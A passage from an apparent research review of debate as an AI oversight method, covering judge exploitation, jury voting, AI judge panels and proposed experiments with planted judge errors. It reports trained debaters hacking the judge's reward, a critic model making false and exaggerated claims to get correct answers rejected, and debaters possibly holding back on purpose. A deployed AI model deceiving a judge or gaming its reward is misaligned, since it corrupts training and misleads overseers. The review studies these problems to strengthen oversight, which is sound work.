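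Two further results fit the incentive model. In one experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak because correct answers won more often. They consider this a mild test, since Alice was following a prompt and had not learned a dishonest goal in earlier training. In another experiment, they used only a fifth of the training problems, and training against the judge carried over to new problems better than training on true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a debater could learn a trick on a few questions and use it on many others, including questions on which honesty would have won.

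The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This made its verdicts less reliable, and Alice quickly exploited it when she had no opponent. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped further. With that reply, Alice was almost as accurate as she had been with the ordinary judge and no reply. The weakened judge's verdicts started out worse but deteriorated about as fast as the ordinary judge's had in the shorter debate. The researchers infer that the speed of deterioration may matter more than the judge's initial quality. They tested only two strengths of judge, so a threshold could lie below the weaker one.

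### When the critic exploits the judge

DeepMind's main results depend on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with the limits, Bob used exaggerated language, and with the weakened judge he often made false claims about Alice's work.

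The reward rule pushes Bob in this direction. When Alice is right, Bob can gain votes only by making her look wrong, so he loses by being honest. In runs that told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. The researchers' online summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares him to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers don't run the debate after training, so they can tolerate lies from Bob as long as Alice still does better by being right.

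Wells and colleagues (2026) ran the mathematics experiment described at the start, in which proposals became more accurate while the critic learned to get correct ones rejected. Their debaters had about 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of their two judges had 8 billion. With the weaker judge, debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods performed similarly. In the longer of the two debate formats, the weaker judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 training steps. The stronger judge's agreement also dropped, but more slowly. Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word.

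However, the incentive that kept proposals improving can fade. With the invented acceptance rates used earlier, 10% for correct solutions and 2% for incorrect ones, honesty gives the proposer an advantage of 8 percentage points, which produces over 99.9% honest play at τ = 0.01. If the critic improves until the judge accepts only 1% of correct solutions and 0.2% of incorrect ones (also invented rates), the advantage shrinks to 0.8 points and honest play falls to 69%. The judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, but now rejects nearly everything, so the proposer has little to learn from.

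It isn't clear why the verdicts held up in DeepMind's runs but deteriorated in those of Wells and colleagues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the model of Wells and colleagues had almost mastered its easier problems at the start, and suggests that they restricted its reasoning for this reason. DeepMind used stronger models, harder problems and short critiques. The two setups differ in too many ways to tell which difference protected the judge.

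The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether the critic has to learn. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found that such critics were enough. To imitate training, its researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On the coding questions, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic without selecting its critiques removed this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference.

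Selection can favour a rare mistake very quickly. If one solution in twenty contains a mistake that the judge prefers to any correct answer, picking the judge's favourite of twenty solutions will choose a mistaken one about 64% of the time. But selection works on one question at a time, so it can't reproduce how a trick spreads from one question to the next, which DeepMind's results suggest is important. Critics that learn may be needed mainly against tricks that spread this way. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from better critiques.

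### When the incentive does not reach the debater

Training may not produce honesty even when the honest advantage is positive. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which the judge never errs. The same question comes up in every round, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent replies, while the other makes the verdict depend on the reply. If the proposer chooses at random, it starts with the false answer and the inconclusive argument a quarter of the time. If the opponent's reply then concedes the point, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and keeps giving the false answer.

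An opponent that tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to avoid this, because in the worst case the proposer uses the conclusive argument and wins every round whatever the opponent does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. In this example, the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In another example, debaters who follow this objective can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. So the advantage of honesty depends on how the opponent actually plays, and a judge who would reward honesty against a strong critic may reward lying if the critic is passive.

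Learning can also be too weak for the incentive to matter. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't necessarily teach models the intended behaviour. But in their main setup the prover received only about 20 updates, and its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim it was defending. Such weak learning corresponds to a large τ in the incentive model, where debaters stay close to their original behaviour whatever the judge rewards. The experiment shows how hard it is to get this protocol working with small models, but it provides little evidence about where longer training would lead.

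### Judges without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can see accuracy fall while reward rises, but a developer who trains a model on questions without known answers sees only the reward. In the invented example, approval rose from 95% to 98% while accuracy fell from 96% to 8%, and the developer could not have known from the approval figures when to stop. This is why DeepMind's researchers care more about the plateau than the higher peak. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on a proposed answer cannot be trusted to track correctness when the model has no reference answer, and that this failure is structural.

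DeepMind's researchers hypothesise that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Debate prevented this in their experiments, but only after they limited Bob's critiques. They could tell the limit was necessary because they could measure accuracy. A developer without known answers could still notice Bob winning nearly every debate, but would find it harder to tell how short his critiques should be, or whether the limit was also removing criticism that the judge needed.

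Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts would help, but could mislead. In DeepMind's runs without Bob, the verdicts and the solutions both got worse. In Wells and colleagues' runs, the verdicts got worse while the solutions improved, so an audit of verdicts alone would have flagged a model that was becoming more accurate. Auditors would also need to check the proposals themselves, which people cannot do reliably.

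DeepMind's researchers suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for known answers. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both judges miss. Training against the weaker judge removes the mistakes that judge can detect, so the ones that remain may be unusually hard for the stronger judge to detect too.

Breaking a question into smaller parts doesn't remove the problem either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could disagree about this even after a debate had narrowed to this single question. Debate would still help if people judged such parts more accurately than the whole, but whether they do in AI safety research is an open question. Elasky and colleagues recommend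 using debate to improve rewards only on tasks with checkable answers until someone has tested it on other tasks.

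## Can several judges correct one another's errors?

Trained debaters learn the weak spots of whichever judge decides their reward. A developer could respond by having several judges read each debate and going by the majority, in the hope that most of them don't share the same weak spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* covers the mathematics behind this hope, which began with the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In the simplest case, every juror is right with the same probability p and the jurors err independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

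p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³,

because either all three jurors are right or exactly two are. Jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% as a group of three and 71.0% as a group of seven. On questions where each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three jurors and 29.0% with seven. Voting therefore removes random error, but it makes a mistake that most jurors are inclined to make even more common.

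### The same vote on four stories

The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues had both kinds of question. Suppose seven people vote on each story, and each person is independently right as often as the readers of that story were:

| Share of single readers who were right | Majority of seven would be right |
|---|---|
| 72% | 90% |
| 66% | 82% |
| 51% | 52% |
| 29% | 11% |

The jury raises average accuracy from about 55% to 59%, but on the last story it lowers the honest advantage from −42 points to −77. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this drop. A model that learned to recognise such stories would gain more by lying about them.

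When jurors are independent and equally accurate, a majority vote moves accuracy further from 50% but never across it. An honest debater who wins 51% of debates before one judge would win about 52.2% before seven. In the learning model from the previous section, that raises honest play after long training from 88% to 99%. If the honest debater wins only 49% before one judge, the jury lowers honest play from 12% to 1%. The jury therefore makes training fail more abruptly, but at the same level of juror accuracy.

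A majority vote can correct one juror's errors if the other jurors have different weaknesses. Suppose one juror is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, and two others are right 70% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right 65.8% of the time, so the honest debater is more likely to win before this jury, even though the dishonest one would be more likely to win before the first juror alone.

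### Mistakes that come from the transcript

Jurors who read the same transcript are also exposed to the same faults in it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 24 debates in which the strongest model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. In eleven of the twelve that concerned logic puzzles, the judge had reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. A juror who reasons differently might have caught these errors.

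The other twelve concerned common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the liar interpreted it to suit the false answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly, and one could not be settled without outside information. More jurors would probably not have helped much with these nine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) traced most of human judges' wrong verdicts in debate to the honest debater, who had usually picked poor quotations. Repeating the debate with new debaters might help in such cases, since they could find better evidence, but polling more people about the same quotations would not.

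### Votes and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues ran the main experiments on juries in debate, with 507 people across five conditions. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of specific statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements for three rounds.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between the specific statements in the debate. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft do not exist will tend to pick the second, which is false. The experimenters recorded beliefs that people already held rather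 than planting them. Where too many people held the true belief or the false one, they dropped some responses at random until the groups were roughly equal. This let them see how often debate corrected a mistake and how often it created one.

The table gives the share of right answers at each stage:

| Who decided | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
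| Majorities in 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| The same 72 groups, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| 127 people who then discussed the debate together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 people who then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among the single judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead of reading a debate, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while their confidence rose by 16 points. A further 89 read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not distinguishable from guessing in this experiment.

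The accuracy of confidence-weighted voting rose by nearly 20 percentage points between the first and second stages, but most of that gain came from the debate. The experimenters formed the groups afterwards from people in three of the conditions who had read the same debate. Across those conditions, single judges were right about 58.6% of the time after the debate. If their errors were independent, majorities in groups of three would be right about 62.8% of the time, and the actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47. With 72 groups, each group percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the results are consistent with either independent or strongly correlated errors.

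The groups' results also follow the majority-vote arithmetic in both directions. Where most members began with a true general belief, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with about 70% for single judges with true beliefs. Where most members began with a false belief, the majority was right 42% of the time, compared with about 44% for single judges with false beliefs. Debate had greatly helped the people with false beliefs, whose groups had been right only 19% of the time beforehand, but they were still right less than half the time, so voting could not raise their accuracy further. With only 36 groups of each type, these figures suggest a pattern that needs to be tested again.

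Weighting jurors' votes by confidence helps if confident jurors are right more often. Carro and colleagues found that judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in the sample. But in the detective stories, the most confident readers were wrong more often than right, so extra weight would have gone to people the stories had misled. A developer would have to know which situation applied before using the weights.

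Group discussion did not make people more accurate. After they talked in a text chat for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, the number who were right went from 80 to 79, but participants' average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If jurors talk, it would be safer to weight their votes by the confidence they reported before the discussion.

### Panels of AI judges

Most training runs will probably use AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that current AI systems will provide the reward for training the next generation, while people design the debate rules and audit the results. A jury of models would be much cheaper than a jury of people.

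Without instructions about what to believe, the AI judges in these experiments answered most questions correctly even before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed half of their AI judges to hold the false general belief and the other half to hold the true one.

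With these instructions, debate pushed single Claude judges further towards the belief they had been given. Those given the true belief went from 91% to 93% correct, and those given the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Other models responded differently, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose judges with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%.

Each panel had three or seven members, and either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. Votes by three copies of Claude were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Panels with a true-belief majority improved from 89% to 95%, while panels with a false-belief majority stayed at 12%. Seven copies did not do reliably better than three. The average was low partly because half of all panels were designed to have a false-belief majority, and their members rarely abandoned that belief. The experiment shows how panels vote when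 most jurors share a misconception, but not how often most jurors would share one in practice.

When the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, discussion moved them toward the majority's answer. In panels of three Claude judges, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%), despite being more confident. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests that Carro and colleagues ran. If it is real, discussion among copies of a model pushes judges toward wrong answers as well as toward the majority.

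In panels that mixed Claude, GPT and Gemini models, mistaken minorities gave way more often than correct ones. In seven-member panels, 28% of mistaken minorities adopted the right answer, while 11% of correct minorities abandoned it. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%.

The variety of models may explain this, but there are two other possible explanations. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, which may have contributed. Mixed panels were also more accurate before any discussion, and judges told to hold a false belief followed that instruction least in these panels. With more members right at the start, conformity would more often pull the others towards the truth. Carro and colleagues did not test voting without discussion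 in mixed panels, which would have been the most direct test of whether different models correct one another's errors.

The model judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were correct. Judges were about ten points more confident when their answer agreed with the belief in their instructions, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges given a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly.

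### How often AI jurors err together

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly AI jurors' errors correlate outside debate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, they asked models which of two responses to an instruction was better. For each jury, they estimated an error correlation ρ, which is 0 if jurors err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Juries that sampled one Qwen3 model several times had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. For MiniMax models, the range was 0.664 to 0.706.

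Yang and colleagues predict a jury's accuracy by letting the jurors' chance of being right, q, vary from question to question. It follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is a single juror's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is small, q stays near p on every question. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so further votes mostly repeat the first. For jurors who are right 60% of the time, the formula gives:

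| Error correlation ρ | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| 0.95 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.2 do slightly worse than three independent ones. At the correlations Yang and colleagues measured, even the less uniform MiniMax juries would gain less than half a point. The formula's predictions for the real juries were typically off by 0.8 points on the main dataset, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8.

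Yang and colleagues found that juries of models from different families also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would produce. They conclude that mixing families doesn't by itself make errors independent when all jurors receive the same prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models on checking students' answers against a reference, then formed every possible jury of three from the best five. Voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%, whereas three independent jurors of that accuracy would have reached nearly 97%. The five models came from two families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so a more varied jury might have gained more. Discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration that Laddha and colleagues tested.

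Neither of these studies had jurors judge a debate. In a debate, jurors might make the same mistakes less often if opposing arguments drew their attention to different things, or more often if one persuasive speech misled them all.

When developers know what causes an error, they can also arrange for it to push judges in different directions. When Carro and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the argument for the true statement first, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 42% when that argument came second. Three copies that all read the true side second would tend to vote for the false one. If each half of an even-sized jury saw a different order, the bias would push the two halves toward opposite answers, and the developer could treat a tie as a warning that order was deciding the votes.

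### Jurors with different misconceptions

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could protect debate from systematic judge errors. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a majority vote preserves an error that most jurors share, however large the jury. They leave open how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how to make juries diverse, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI systems.

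The tree model from earlier gives a way to test the argument. Take the ten-round debate with one sound reply to each challenge, where any misjudged leaf can cost the honest debater the win, and let three jurors vote on the leaf question. In one version, their misconceptions are unrelated. In another, all three share a tenth of their misconceptions and the rest are unrelated. The honest debater then loses this often:

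| Leaves that each juror gets wrong | One judge | Three jurors, unrelated errors | Three jurors, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.7% | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 26% | 72% |

If the jurors' errors are unrelated, a jury of three is wrong about a leaf only when at least two jurors are wrong about it, so its error rate is about three times the square of a single juror's. Losses therefore stay close to zero when jurors rarely err and climb steeply as their error rate rises, which is much closer to threshold failure than the pattern with a single judge. To keep losses below 5%, each juror can be wrong on about one leaf in 245, compared with only one in 20,000 for a single judge. With seven jurors, losses would rise even more slowly at low error rates.

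When the jurors share a tenth of their misconceptions, losses at low error rates still rise in proportion to the jurors' error rate, but at about a tenth of the level for a single judge. Adding jurors can't improve on that factor of ten, because voting can't correct the misconceptions they share. Losses now stay below 5% as long as each juror is wrong on no more than about one leaf in 2,000.

A developer who knows only each juror's error rate can't assume that the majority will be wrong no more often than a single juror. Suppose three jurors are each wrong on at most 1% of questions, the kind of limit that *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* relies on. One is wrong on question groups A and B, another on A and C, and the third on B and C, where each group makes up 0.5% of all questions. Two jurors are then wrong on every question in all three groups, so the majority is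 wrong on 1.5% of questions, compared with 1% for each juror. The developer can assume a lower error limit for the jury than for one judge only with separate evidence that the jurors' mistakes seldom coincide.

Training the debaters makes such evidence go out of date. Suppose each juror has ten blind spots, equally common in ordinary questions, and all the jurors share just one of them. A dishonest debater trained against a single juror could exploit any of the ten, but only the shared one works reliably against the whole jury. The debater may take longer to find that one, but training will reward its use as soon as it is found. If the debater then brings it into most debates, the jurors' errors will nearly always coincide, although only a tenth did before training. Carro and colleagues did not test this, but they note that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial for a jury to withstand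 any claim an adversary could make.

The most useful differences between jurors are therefore in how they check an argument. In the drug-trial debate, three lay readers of different ages and political views might all skip the phrase "with at least one follow-up visit". A better jury would include someone who counts the patients in every table and someone who checks each quotation for qualifications. But if only one of the three notices the missing patients, the other two outvote that juror and the liar wins. That juror would need to tell the others about the flaw before the vote, which brings back the discussion that made uniform AI panels conform.

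## Which experiments would show whether failure is gradual or abrupt?

No debate experiment so far has varied the judge's errors by known amounts. To find out whether failure is gradual or abrupt, experimenters would have to set the judge's error rate themselves. They could start with a judge who makes almost no mistakes, add mistakes of a known kind at a known rate, and let the debaters adapt.

### Planting errors in an accurate judge

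Researchers have already run such experiments for training without an opponent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker decides whether an answer earns a reward. In one, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model never learned to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the chance of a reward, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

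Random errors did much less harm. In another of the studies, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. A debate version of these experiments would show whether this still holds when the model faces an opponent.

Invented drug trials would be convenient material. A program could write the trial reports and keep a record of every fact in them, so the experimenters would know the right answer to each leaf question and how many sound replies the honest debater has. The judge looks up the answer in the record, except on a share ε of questions where the experimenters have planted an error. They could plant the same share in three ways:

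- The judge errs at random, with a new draw each time a question comes up.
- The judge always errs on a fixed list of questions that have nothing visible in common.
- The judge always errs on questions with a visible feature, such as a qualifying phrase.

If ε is 1%, the honest debater should lose about 1% of debates to random errors, because nobody can predict them. A fixed list of errors does more damage only if debaters learn what is on it, which the experimenters can limit by using new trials for each debate. Errors on qualifying phrases could do far more damage, because a debater can use such phrases in many debates. The difference between the results for the list and the phrases would measure how well debaters steer debates towards the judge's weaknesses.

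The experimenters would then move the same errors to another step of the judging procedure. The tree model predicts that extra rounds can remove the losses from mistakes at the leaves if each challenge has two independent sound replies, but that they cannot remove all the losses from mistakes about how sub-claims bear on a claim.

A person or an AI model can also serve as the judge, with a program changing some of the judge's answers before the debate continues. The judge's own mistakes then limit what the experiment can detect. Adding errors on 0.3% of questions reveals little if the judge is already wrong on 5%. The program should alter the judge's actual answers instead of replacing them with slightly wrong versions of the truth. *RoPoLL* (2026) describes a test that replaced some scores from panels of AI judges with the true score plus random noise. The panels' combined scores improved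 as more scores were replaced, presumably because the noisy scores were more accurate than the real judges' scores.

### Letting the debaters adapt

The experimenters would train a new pair of debaters against the flawed judge at each error rate. A version that needs less compute would tell the debaters what the judge gets wrong. This would show what they could do with that knowledge, but not whether they would discover the errors through training.

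Verdict accuracy is easy to measure by assigning one debater the true answer and the other a false one. The honest advantage is harder to measure because it compares the best that each strategy can do. Experimenters could freeze the honest debater and keep training the liar until it stops improving, then do the reverse. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, suggests a similar check for debaters that deliberately hold back during training. If further training of the opponent does not reduce the frozen debater's reward much, that is evidence that the frozen debater was not holding back. To measure trained honesty, experimenters would let the model choose its own answers during training, then question it afterwards without a debate.

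Since the experimenters know where every error is, they can also count how often debaters reach one. This gives ε on the induced distribution without extra experiments, and they can plot each result against both error rates.

### What each shape predicts

Experiments could test the tree model's predictions for three kinds of failure. The model predicts gradual failure when debaters cannot foresee the judge's errors at the leaves. It predicts threshold failure when the claim is false and the honest debater has two independent challenges. It predicts brittle failure when the claim is true, each challenge has one sound reply, and the opponent can foresee every error. The table gives the judge error rates at which the honest debater would lose 10%, 50% and 90% of debates.

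| Rounds | Gradual | Threshold | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 17%, 46%, 77% | 5.1%, 29%, 68% |
| 2 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 24%, 43%, 65% | 2.6%, 16%, 44% |
| 4 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 32%, 40%, 50% | 0.66%, 4.2%, 13% |
| 8 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 37%, 39%, 40% | 0.04%, 0.27%, 0.90% |

Under gradual failure, each extra percentage point of judge error lowers accuracy by the same amount, regardless of the number of rounds. Under threshold failure, the drop in accuracy becomes steeper as debates get longer but stays near an error rate of 38%. Under brittle failure, the whole drop moves towards an error rate of zero as debates get longer. With a single round, the threshold and brittle curves are both fairly smooth, so researchers testing short debates could easily mistake either for gradual failure.

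Even a small experiment could therefore help distinguish these kinds of failure if it varied the number of rounds. With an error rate of 20%, going from two rounds to four would leave the honest debater's loss rate at 20% under gradual failure, cut it from 6% to below 0.1% under threshold failure, and raise it from 59% to 97% under brittle failure. Repeating the comparison at a 45% error rate would check for a threshold, because under threshold failure the extra rounds should now raise the loss rate, from 54% to 74%. Real debates will mix these cases, so the results may fall between the columns.

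Comparing one biased judge with an unbiased one can't show whether failure is gradual or abrupt. Suppose accuracy is 80% with the unbiased judge and 70% when experimenters plant errors on 10% of questions. Accuracy might have fallen steadily, by one percentage point for each percentage point of error. It might have stayed at 80% until the error rate reached 9%, then started to fall, with a collapse soon to follow. Or it might have dropped to 70% at an error rate of 1% and stayed there, because the error matters only for certain questions and debaters already exploit it on all of them. At an error rate of 5%, accuracy would be 75% in the first case, 80% in the second and 70% in the third.

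Kenton and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* recommends measuring how much a protocol would amplify existing mistakes if developers used it for training. The slope of the curve measures this. A slope of 3 means that each additional percentage point of judge error lowers accuracy by three points. A constant slope would let a developer extrapolate a little beyond the tested error rates, but doing so near a threshold would be unsafe.

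### An abrupt change that comes from training

Trained honesty can change abruptly even when verdict accuracy declines smoothly, because long training magnifies small differences in reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this mathematically for training without an opponent. It defines J as the share of right answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this model, wrong answers die out during training if J is positive and take over if J is negative, even if J is very close to zero.

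Experiments only partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report a test on programming tasks in which a correct checker led to a score of 20.8. Two flawed checkers had a J of 0.3, but the one whose errors were mostly rejections of right answers led to a score of 16.0, while the one whose errors were mostly acceptances of wrong answers led to 14.6. So the kind of error matters, not just J. One Llama model also collapsed when experimenters reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

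To find the cause of a sudden drop in trained honesty, experimenters would vary the length of training and the number of debate rounds separately. If the drop gets steeper with more training while the debates stay the same, training is magnifying a small disadvantage. If verdict accuracy also drops more steeply in longer debates, the structure of the argument is at least partly responsible. Stopping training earlier might help with the effect of training, but it would do little about a problem in the argument's structure.

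### How many judgments and how many training runs

To measure a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

independent judgments. Eight error rates need about 3,080. Testing three kinds of error at four debate lengths would raise this to 36,960, which is affordable for AI judges but probably not for people.

Liu and colleagues paid their participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes and excluded 31 of 400. At the same rates, 3,080 usable verdicts would require about 3,340 people and $15,000 in base pay. A human experiment with eight error rates would therefore fit well within a normal research budget if it tested only one kind of error at one length.

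If the result at each level has a margin of five points, the difference between two levels has a margin of about seven. Detecting a bend in the curve from three equally spaced levels means comparing the middle level with the average of the outer two, and the change in slope between the two steps has a margin of about 12 points. All eight levels together can reveal smaller bends, but only if some of them fall where the curve bends. A first batch might use error rates of 0, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 40%. A second batch would fill in the gap where the results changed most. In the eight-round threshold example, the first batch would show only that the results change somewhere between 20% and 40%.

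The judgments also have to be independent, and many verdicts on a few debates are not. Accuracy on the four detective stories ranged from 29% to 72%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.13 between verdicts on the same story. At that correlation, 385 verdicts on four stories would give only as much information as about 29 independent ones, with a margin of error of 18 points. Spreading them over 40 stories would cut the margin to about seven points. Using the same questions at every error rate would also help, because differences between questions would largely cancel out.

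Repeating debates on the same question is still useful for finding out whether each question has its own threshold, meaning a narrow range of ε over which the honest debater goes from winning most debates to losing most of them. An AI judge could decide 50 debates on each question at each value of ε, which would be enough to distinguish a question the honest debater wins 80% of the time from one it wins 20% of the time.

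For trained honesty, the number of training runs matters more than the number of judgments. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. With one run per error rate, chance alone could produce a jagged curve or an apparent threshold. Ten runs per error rate would measure the share that collapse to within about 31 percentage points, and testing eight error rates would take 80 runs. In its agenda on reinforcement learning, the Alignment Project asks for oversight experiments that work with small models, partly because positive results have so far often required very large ones. Such experiments would make 80 runs much more practical.

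### Separating a weak judge from a leaning one

A judge's error rate can rise because the judge has become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or because the judge has started to favour one verdict. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and F the share of false claims that the judge accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

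d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a judge who cannot tell true from false. The criterion, c, is 0 for a judge who favors neither accepting nor rejecting claims, and negative for one who accepts them too readily.

The two judges of drug studies described earlier are each wrong 20% of the time. The first, who rejects 20% of sound studies and accepts 20% of flawed ones, has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. The second, who rejects 2% of sound studies and accepts 38% of flawed ones, has a d′ of 2.36 and a c of −0.87. The second judge is better at telling sound studies from flawed ones but accepts studies too easily. Without that bias, and with the same sensitivity, this judge would be wrong only about 12% of the time. Instructions to be more sceptical might achieve that,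 but they would not help the first judge, who has no such bias.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to five AI models that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error. The researchers also varied, in four steps, how thoroughly the recommending system claimed to have checked its work. They expected these claims might make the checking models gullible, but the models still caught over 99% of the errors. Instead, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. If it caught every error, its overall accuracy fell from 71% to 52%, which would look like a loss of skill to anyone who saw only the accuracy figure. The models were always shown the review that revealed the error, so the experiment did not test errors that are hard to find.

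In a debate, the same calculation can separate truth-neutral biases from falsehood-favouring ones. Let H be how often judges pick a manipulative debater who is telling the truth, and F how often they pick one who is lying. A truth-neutral bias changes the judges' leaning, c, while a falsehood-favouring bias lowers their sensitivity, d′. In the detective-story experiment, H was about 60% and F about 57%, so c was −0.21 and d′ only 0.08. But d′ was only about 0.05 in the original debates, so judges had almost no sensitivity to lose. An experiment on falsehood-favouring biases should therefore start with debates that people judge well. If judges are right 75% of the time and have no leaning, d′ is 1.35, and 385 verdicts would measure it to within about 0.27.

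Under the proposal to model judges with signal detection theory, judges would rate the truth of every sub-claim and their confidence in each rating before naming a winner. This would measure both their error rate on sub-claims and their final verdict in the same debates, which human studies have not yet done. Rating every sub-claim may make judges more careful, so experimenters should skip the ratings in a random half of the debates and compare the verdicts between the two halves.

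### People as judges, and models that imitate them

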